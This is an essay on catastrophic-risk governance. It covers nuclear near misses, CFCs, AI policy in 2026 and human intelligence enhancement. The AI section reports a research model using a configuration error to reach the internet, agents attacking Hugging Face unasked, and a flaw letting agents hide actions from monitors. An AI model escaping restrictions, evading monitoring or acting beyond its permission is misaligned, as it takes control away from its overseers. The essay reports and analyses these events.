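Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument appeared to show too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. He recommended abandoning both nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

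A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to refute him. On an American aircraft carrier, crews with an average age of about twenty launch and land jets within a minute of each other on a pitching deck, surrounded by fuel and explosives, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first, plenty of backup and constant training. Authority also moved to whoever was closest to the problem, so even a junior sailor could stop a landing. On this view, ordinary people can run a very dangerous system safely if they organise themselves well.

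The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that seemed to favour the Berkeley group, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever exploded by accident. But he found a long series of close calls. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for fighters carrying nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his headlights.

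Sagan also found a case in which a backup created a danger. The US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base was still there if contact with it failed. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the radar station, commanders in the United States might have seen something much like the start of a Soviet attack.

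Sagan concluded that this history fitted Perrow's theory better. He also doubted that the organisations had learned as much as they should have, because people who expect blame tend to hide or explain away their mistakes. A defender of the Berkeley group can reply that somebody stopped each of these incidents, which is what backup and alert staff are for. Neither theory predicts how many close calls a reliable organisation should have, so much of the evidence against either can be made to fit it.

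### How little a clean record proves

The strongest evidence for ordinary competence is that nuclear war has not happened. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it $p$. The chance of 80 years without a war is then $(1-p)^{80}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/80}\approx 3.7\%$$

Statisticians estimate a rough upper limit on the yearly risk by dividing three by the number of clean years, which gives 3/80, or 3.75%. If the yearly risk were higher, a run of 80 clean years would happen less than one time in twenty, so the record is strong evidence against a higher risk. All lower risks remain possible at this level of confidence, and they have very different implications.

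| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a war | Chance of a further century without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 92% | about 90% |
| 1% | about 45% | about 37% |
| 3.7% | about 5% | about 2% |

The record fits the first row best but would not be surprising under the second. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The real risk has also varied a great deal, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most years since.

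The record is even less informative about extinction, because nobody would be left to examine it. Imagine a thousand civilizations that each face a 5% yearly risk of extinction and a thousand that each face 0.01%. After 80 years, only about 17 of the first group still exist, but their historians find the same clean record as historians in the second group. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from having survived. This problem is less severe for nuclear war, because a war that left many survivors would appear in their records.

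Near misses are useful here because people survive to count them, but they still need interpretation. The wrongly wired alarm at Volk Field was several steps away from a war, and nobody knows how likely each remaining step was. When a planned safeguard stops an incident, that is some evidence that the safeguards work, but an incident that ends because an officer happened to have a car nearby is mostly evidence of danger.

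### Why some cases went better than others

| Case | Number of producers | Substitutes | Visibility of harm | Room for trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few large companies made most of them | Good ones within years | High, through air samples | Large, since the damage built up slowly |
| Smallpox | None, as the virus was natural | No need for one, as nobody gained from the disease | High, because of the rash | Large, since a failed campaign could start again |
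| Nuclear weapons | Nine states | Alliances, for some states | Plants and tests are hard to hide, but accidents stayed secret | Almost none once a war begins |
| Biological weapons | Potentially many, since vaccine plants use similar equipment | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Very low | Some for a local leak, little for a contagious agent |

Institutions succeeded where the harm was visible and there was plenty of time to correct mistakes. CFCs were also made by few companies, and the largest, DuPont, had a commercial reason to develop replacements once regulation looked likely. Institutions did badly at controlling biological weapons, mostly because outsiders could not see them. Their record on nuclear weapons is between the two. Enriching uranium takes large plants and rare skills, which has limited how many countries have nuclear weapons, but none of those countries has found a substitute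 it trusts enough to disarm completely.

Four cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and anyone choosing cases today already knows how they turned out. The cases do suggest that the people who handled CFCs well were no more intelligent than those who handled germ weapons badly. Greater intelligence might still change the features themselves. If chemists had taken thirty years to find replacements for CFCs, the Montreal Protocol would probably have been much weaker, and a cheap device that detected secret weapons laboratories from outside would make the Biological Weapons Convention more like the Protocol. This is a good reason to think more intelligence would be useful, but in the Soviet case inspections might have been enough.

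### AI in 2026 as a test in progress

Advanced AI, like CFCs, has few producers. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a handful of American and Chinese companies lead the field. But AI's benefits are much harder to replace than those of CFCs, and there is less agreement about its harm. Nielsen points out that Szilard and Einstein could take detailed claims about fissionable material to President Roosevelt. People who fear superintelligent AI have trouble making such detailed claims, because any route to disaster they can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find.

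Companies have begun to hold back on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. So far this looks like trial and error, with errors small enough to recover from.

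Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, which makes Claude, doubts that such corrections can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

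On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even a six-week halt to all progress would cancel less than a quarter of what that speed-up adds in a year, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has, however, moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred other employees.

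Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

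Critics and companies disagree mostly about how much time alignment needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. This is a fair objection to any formula that treats the chance of disaster, $p$, as constant, but it doesn't establish how much they must do. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Lifland is right, no American slowdown could be long enough without China's agreement.

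OpenAI responded on the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal conflicts with the idea of handing the problem to a much greater intelligence. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

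Measuring compliance with OpenAI's proposed limits would be harder than sampling the air for CFC-11. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that laboratories' perplexity scores are difficult to compare, that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

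Governments have mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no legal force or penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and sets no detailed standards for the auditors. The accord does call for outside checks, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not. But the Soviet Union violated the Convention for years even though it was binding, and a company that broke the accord would risk much less.

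It is too early to measure the accord's results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and companies met on 3 December and set the first target dates. The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation in early October.

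In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States and create a department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, and said that governments were too often "playing catch-up" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Ozone diplomacy was at roughly this stage about a decade before the Montreal Protocol.

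The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training an AI system with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. That is a little less than companies had used to train several models already released by 2025. Training with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods, because such methods could make limits on computing power useless.

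This design makes AI more like the cases that institutions handled well, because chips are easier to count than germs and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect now, but say that the political will does not exist. They also accept that it has serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

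Public pressure for an AI treaty is still modest. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in November to demand one between the United States and China, according to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*. Delay would make the treaty harder to enforce, because better methods increase what developers can do with the same amount of computing. A limit of $10^{24}$ operations would permit more dangerous systems each year. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. If governments took that long to act on AI, they would probably need a very different treaty.

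## Whether more intelligence would reduce the danger

Suppose a dangerous technology needs another 30 years of research at today's pace, and a safeguard against it needs 40. The world is then exposed for ten years. If greater intelligence doubles the speed of all research, the technology arrives after 15 years and the safeguard after 20. The world is exposed for five years instead of ten, but the technology still arrives before the safeguard.

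No equal speed-up can change the order. If intelligence speeds up research on the hazard by a factor $a$ and research on the safeguard by a factor $b$, the safeguard comes first only if

$$\frac{40}{b}<\frac{30}{a},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{b}{a}>\frac{4}{3}$$

Work on the safeguard therefore has to speed up by more than a third relative to work on the hazard.

| Case | Hazard arrives (year) | Safeguard arrives (year) | Years exposed |
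|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| All research twice as fast | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Research twice as fast, but 15 years of the safeguard's work can't speed up | 15 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Hazard twice as fast, safeguard three times as fast | 15 | 13.3 | None |

The third row may be the most realistic for dangers that need a treaty. Clever people can design inspections quickly, but governments still take years to trust one another, so a general rise in intelligence would lengthen the period of exposure. If the hazard instead depends on something slow, such as building large enrichment plants, extra intelligence helps the safeguard more than the hazard.

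How much a shorter interval helps depends on the kind of danger. If each year of exposure carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, cutting ten years to five lowers the total risk from about 40% to 23%. A recipe for a lethal virus that thousands of laboratories could follow would pose this kind of continuing risk. But if the danger does its damage as soon as it arrives, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of superintelligent AI, five years of exposure are as bad as ten, and doubling the speed of research only brings the disaster forward by 15 years.

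### The reversal test

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways of raising human intelligence, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably lower the existential risk from AI. He begins by arguing that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and that it is implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

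The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test in 2006 to expose bias towards the status quo. It applies to people who think it would be bad to raise some quantity. If they think it would also be bad to lower it, they are claiming that the present value is about ideal, and they should explain why.

A less intelligent species would probably never have invented nuclear weapons, but the weapons now exist. A less intelligent population would inherit them and have fewer people able to spot a faulty warning system, so it is hard to see how losing intelligence now would make anyone safer.

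A better reply comes from *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which Benson-Tilsen collects the reasons against his own position. Laws, schools and professional norms have adapted to people as they are, so a fast rise or fall in intelligence could disrupt whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology. This would explain why the present level of intelligence is better than a slightly higher or lower one. The objection is weaker against a slow change. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and institutions coped, although psychologists dispute how much of that rise was a real gain in intelligence.

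The test also can't show how large an increase would have to be to reduce the danger. Even if the present level isn't the safest, a small increase could be worse than none.

### Why safety may need more ideas

Benson-Tilsen's main argument is that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. A pile of nuclear material that melts down is much easier to make than one that produces usable energy. More intelligence should therefore help people who want a good result more than it helps people who will accept any large effect.

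He thinks the argument is stronger when people get only one attempt at safety, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe is the case with superintelligent AI. A company trying to build more capable AI can learn from many failures, but the people trying to make it safe would have to rely far more on theory. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, where he expected cognitive enhancement to help more with controlling AI than with building it.

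The argument is sound, but it covers only relative gains, and the danger also depends on absolute gains. Suppose a hazard requires one insight and its safeguard requires five, and researchers have the same chance of finding each insight by some date, independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each insight | Hazard found | Safeguard found | Hazard found without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
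| 50% | 50% | 3% | 48% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 37% |

From the first row to the second, the safeguard becomes more than five times as likely, as Benson-Tilsen would predict. But the danger in the last column also rises, because people who would have found neither the safeguard nor the hazard now often find the hazard. Only a larger improvement brings the danger below where it started.

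If the hazard already exists, this problem disappears, and the chance of having no safeguard falls steadily, from 97% to 83% to 41%. The narrow-targets argument is therefore most convincing for nuclear weapons, and for AI if companies will build dangerous systems soon anyway. It is least convincing for the recipes for ruin that Nielsen fears, which nobody has found yet.

Benson-Tilsen also expects indirect benefits. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify a gamble on superintelligent AI. Researchers who were more intelligent might also see the danger in their own work sooner. He says a researcher can now dismiss critics who know less about AI, but this would be harder if many clearly more capable people gave the same warning.

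This last hope assumes that very able people would agree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly exaggerated. Today's top experts therefore disagree, though far more able people might come to agree.

### Why dangerous research may gain more

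Benson-Tilsen does not believe every argument in his second essay, but says some give him real pause. He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, since he thinks restricting it to good people would be largely infeasible and morally fraught. He is also considering a large effect, perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points.

He divides research on AI capabilities into "Red" and "Blue". Red research uses large data centres to scale up ideas that already work. Blue research looks for new ideas, and people can do it on ordinary computers. Extra intelligence would speed up Blue research more, because Red research is limited more by money and chips than by the difficulty of the ideas. Blue research is also much harder to regulate. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have trouble defining which ideas to prohibit. A more intelligent population would therefore probably make it harder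 to enforce the limits on training research in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

Regulators would gain less from greater intelligence. Explaining the danger of AI to millions of people takes work, even though the explanation is not especially difficult, and legislators need time to change their minds and negotiate. Most legislators are also already alive and would get little enhancement. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to tax evasion and media piracy, where enforcement can fail rather suddenly once evasion becomes easy enough.

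Alignment research is also short of ideas, so it would speed up, but he gives several reasons why it might speed up less than capabilities research. In capabilities research, a hundred people can try a hundred training methods at once and combine the ones that work. In alignment, each researcher has to learn the same known obstacles before exploring new approaches, and the most important problems may appear only in systems that nobody has built. Alignment also takes patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests hardly measure. If enhancement doubled the speed of capabilities research and made alignment research only one and a half times as fast, the hazard in the earlier example would arrive after 15 years and the safeguard after about 27.

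OpenAI can now test its restrictions on real agents, which seems to weaken the claim that alignment researchers have little to experiment on. But nobody knows how much of what it learns from these tests will apply to far more capable systems.

Benson-Tilsen also concedes that alignment benefits most from a few extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research can use many moderately intelligent ones. He lists this as a reason against enhancement, but it could count in favour, because a general rise in intelligence would increase the number of extremely intelligent people by a larger factor. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they are normally distributed and everyone's rises by 15 points, the number of people above 130 rises about sevenfold and the number above 160 more than fortyfold.

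His most general worry is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control.

One of his readers thought there was evidence for this. Several million people probably have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even after years of public warnings. The reader concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. But almost nobody of any ability works on this problem, so it is more useful to compare the rates at which people above and below 145 work on it. If one in ten thousand people above 145 worked on AI risk and one in a million of everyone else did, intelligence would be closely related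 to working on the problem, even though very few people in either group did so.

Benson-Tilsen has a standard reply to objections like these. If society steers clever people into dangerous work, or needs wisdom more than cleverness, he says that fixing this is a difficult problem, and difficult problems need more brainpower. This is true, but he could say the same about any harm that intelligence causes, and it doesn't show that the extra brainpower would fix the problem before making it worse.

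### The evolutionary record

Klotz (2026) takes the philosophical case against intelligence much further in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, where he questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive at all. He proposes judging it by how long lineages last, because people naturally favour measures of success on which they do well, such as technology. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. In the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs, small bodies, varied diets and burrowing helped animals survive, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the factors. Mammals with larger brains also seem to face a higher risk of extinction today, because they breed slowly.

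Klotz then describes an "existential risk paradox," in which general intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species using it. People took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks the paradox may follow from intelligence itself, since any ability to change the world in powerful ways will exceed the ability to predict the results. He concludes that even a well-aligned AI system with general intelligence could pose the same danger.

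The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a lineage of many species against a single species, and because it picks one of the longest-lived lineages on Earth. More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and hardly any of them had anything like human intelligence. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so humans, at 300,000 years, haven't yet done badly. Klotz acknowledges the survivorship bias, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have at least shown that they can last.

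The mass extinctions prove little about human intelligence, because no animal alive at the time could have foreseen an asteroid impact. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. No other species has had any way to defend itself against an asteroid impact.

Strategies other than intelligence may also endanger the species that use them. Cyanobacteria, one of Klotz's examples of success, filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago. Some geologists think the oxygen destroyed the methane that had kept the planet warm, and that most of the planet's surface then froze, which would have threatened the cyanobacteria too.

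These objections don't refute Klotz's point that people seem to create existential risks faster than they learn to control them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 6 from human-made ones. These figures are largely guesses, but if they are even roughly right, deflecting asteroids makes up for very little of the danger that intelligence has created.

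Even so, Klotz compares species that have general intelligence with species that don't. People who already have nuclear weapons and gene-editing tools cannot give up their general intelligence. They have to decide whether somewhat more of it would help, and the fossil record contains no case of a species with such technologies becoming more intelligent.

### What experiments have found

Economists have tested whether more intelligent people cooperate better. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave volunteers a test of abstract reasoning and put higher and lower scorers into separate sessions. Pairs within each session played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round,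 the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation rose until it was nearly universal among the higher scorers, and declined among the lower scorers. The gap grew from small differences in how players responded when a partner had just cooperated. It disappeared when the researchers made further rounds less likely.

Players have more to lose by defecting when another round is more likely. Suppose two cooperators earn 48 points each per round, two defectors earn 25 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator earns 50. The partner cooperates until betrayed and defects from then on. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a pair plays four rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns an average of 192 points and immediate defection earns 125. With a 50% chance, the averages are 96 and 75, so defecting loses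 21 points instead of 67.

The more intelligent players seem to have cooperated more because they were better at seeing the benefits of cooperation and sticking to a strategy that secured them, probably not because they were kinder. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more at first, but that effect faded. The finding about intelligence is encouraging for arms control, where the same states deal with one another for decades and can respond to cheating. It is much less encouraging for a surprise attack that leaves the victim unable to respond.

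In a later study, the same economists mixed higher and lower scorers. Overall cooperation and earnings were higher than when the groups played separately, and the lower scorers gained more than the higher scorers lost. So a minority of more intelligent people might improve cooperation among the rest. But the players were volunteers with small sums at stake, and they faced no political pressure over their choices.

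Safety also depends on people accepting evidence they dislike. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 American adults a small table of results from an invented experiment. Some were told that the experiment tested a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Someone who looks only at the largest number might conclude that the cream works, but 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others. Most people misread the table, though the more numerate did much better.

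Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and this time their politics affected whether they found the correct answer. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find it when it supported their political side than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the difference was only 25 points. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people use their skill mainly when they dislike the quick answer. If so, a more intelligent public might disagree even more about whether a technology is dangerous.

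This result has not held up well. A team led by Emil Persson repeated the study in 2021 with a plan registered in advance, and did not find that numeracy made political bias worse. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Greater ability probably doesn't make people read evidence in a more partisan way, but these studies also give little reason to think it makes them less partisan.

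The psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied whether intelligent people recognise their own biases. In the first study of *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), they gave 482 students descriptions of several common biases, such as judging a decision by how it turned out. The students rated how likely they and the average student were to show each bias. Most considered themselves less biased than others, and this blind spot was at least as large, if anything slightly larger, among students with higher test scores.

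West and colleagues also gave the students tasks that revealed the biases, and those without a blind spot did no better at avoiding them. This counts against the possibility that intelligent students who claim to be less biased than average are right. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people more intelligent than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising. Nothing in the ordinary range of intelligence suggests that this skill grows with intelligence, though a study of students is weak evidence about far more intelligent minds.

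### Whether morals should come first

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think we need better motives more than greater intelligence. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, they point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. A life is like a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. Somebody could permanently end all worthwhile life on Earth, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could guarantee that such life will continue for ever.

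Persson and Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which would give more people the means of mass destruction. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use them, so cognitive enhancement is dangerous in this respect until people also become more moral. Persson and Savulescu want research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, because they think education has improved people's morals too slowly.

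Persson and Savulescu fear that extra intelligence favours the wicked because harming is easier than helping. Benson-Tilsen starts from the same asymmetry but thinks that extra intelligence favours the good, because helping is the harder task. Both can be right about different technologies. If the means of destruction already exist, clever people can add little to the danger and a good deal to the defence. But if a destructive method is still one discovery away, faster science may lead to it.

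The philosopher John Harris finds Persson and Savulescu's premise absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he argued that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. He also pointed out that a permanent safeguard, such as the eradication of smallpox, can save at least as many lives as the disease had taken. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradication took a ten-year worldwide campaign, and that terrorists releasing a modified virus at major airports could kill as many people far sooner. They are right about the speed of an attack, but eradication has kept saving lives for nearly fifty years.

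Harris and Savulescu debated the matter publicly in Belgrade in 2013. In the transcript, *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (2015), Harris worries that drugs which increase sympathy would make people rush to help whoever is in front of them and neglect those far away who need help more. He wants more imagination and better reasoning, so that people can extend their concern to the whole world. He also says people sometimes need anger and violence, for example to protect a child.

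Savulescu said that within a decade people would be able to make weapons like smallpox in a backyard laboratory, and that it would take only one person in seven billion to use one. That decade has passed without such an attack. Canadian scientists did build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. But they were experienced virologists with a proper laboratory, so Savulescu seems to have been right that such weapons are becoming easier to make, but too pessimistic about how quickly.

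His figure of one person in seven billion is also a problem for moral enhancement. If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, reforming most would-be attackers does little good, as with Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The people who most need the treatment are the least likely to volunteer for it.

Persson and Savulescu have a better answer to Harris on ordinary wrongdoing. People often know what is right and fail to do it, and more intelligence wouldn't obviously help someone whose problem is weakness of will. They accept that reasoning can defeat racist beliefs, but doubt that it removes the underlying hostility to strangers. The cooperation experiments give Harris some support, because the more intelligent players behaved better without any change to their motives, but those players had a selfish reason to behave well.

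It is also unclear what would count as a moral drug. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow objects that if changing someone's feelings for the better is moral enhancement, then alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can be moral enhancers too.

### Whether the two can come apart

Fenton notes in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that developing moral enhancements, such as drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic, would require a great deal of new science, which cognitive enhancement would speed up. Scientific progress may also give malicious people new weapons, but moral enhancement won't arrive without it.

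Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu undervalue science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. She replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and could be very large for people facing disease or crop failure. She adds that progress might also lower the risk of catastrophe if enhanced scientists found an answer to climate change.

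Persson and Savulescu deny that they wanted to halt cognitive enhancement. They ask why people can't have both, with cognitively enhanced scientists putting some of their effort into moral enhancement. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it gives up the claim that moral improvement must come first. They also admit that moral enhancement will take time, "quite possibly too much time". They have therefore proposed a second safeguard without showing that it will be ready before the danger arrives.

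In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which is more than collecting facts. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his friendships collapse and he can no longer make everyday decisions. He knows more than most people, but his intellectual life has gone wrong because he lacks wisdom. Since wisdom is also a moral good, they conclude, anyone who aims at real cognitive enhancement is already aiming at some moral improvement, and cognitive enhancement is less risky than Persson and Savulescu suppose.

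This argument relies too much on the word "enhancement". A pill that doubled a terrorist's memory would have the same effect whether or not philosophers called it cognitive enhancement. The danger comes from what laboratories can produce, and they will probably find ways to improve memory and concentration long before they find ways to improve wisdom. Cognitive and moral enhancement do sometimes overlap, though. Harris and Savulescu agreed that Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, helps children both to learn and to control violent impulses. Researchers would have to examine other drugs one by one to see whether they do the same.

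Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, offer a way out of Fenton's dilemma. They first strengthen the dilemma by showing that delaying cognitive enhancement also delays moral enhancement, and call the result a "spinning wheel of delays". They then propose two stages. In the first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would get cognitive enhancement. The second would begin once those researchers had produced safe and effective moral enhancement. Anyone could then choose moral enhancement, and only those who did could also have cognitive enhancement.

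They expect the objection that one of the chosen researchers might be dangerous. They reply that people who want to destroy humanity are rare, that a small group is very unlikely to include one, and that psychological screening would lower the chance further. But the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who developed vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although a scientific panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the laboratory had employed the attacker for years, despite having every reason to screen its staff.

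The second stage also does nothing about people who skip both treatments, so an attacker of ordinary intelligence could still use whatever weapons faster science had made easy to acquire. And the entry requirement works only while authorities control the supply, which would be difficult if the enhancement were a cheap pill. Gordon and Ragonese accept that the enhancement might escape that control, but think the risk is worth taking because the present situation is already dangerous.

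Their proposal has an advantage over a general rise in intelligence because it speeds up the safeguard without directly speeding up the hazard. Suppose effective moral enhancement is the safeguard that needs 40 years, ignoring the time needed to develop the researchers' own enhancement. If the researchers work twice as fast, they finish in 20 years, ten years before the hazard arrives. But if their enhancement leaks at the start and everyone else also works twice as fast, the hazard arrives after 15 years, five years before the safeguard is ready.

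## Raising the intelligence of individual people

Gordon and Ragonese's plan depends on a treatment that makes researchers more intelligent, and no such treatment exists yet. The only genetic method on sale lets parents choose among their embryos. It adds a few IQ points at best, and the child won't do research for at least twenty years. Advocates of strong enhancement want 30 to 50 points, and the methods that might add that much depend on techniques nobody has made work in people.

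### How embryo selection works

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of several hundred thousand people with their results on a cognitive test and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the result. These estimates become the weights in a polygenic score. If an embryo carries $x_i$ copies of variant $i$ (none, one or two) and the variant's weight is $w_i$, the embryo's score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$.

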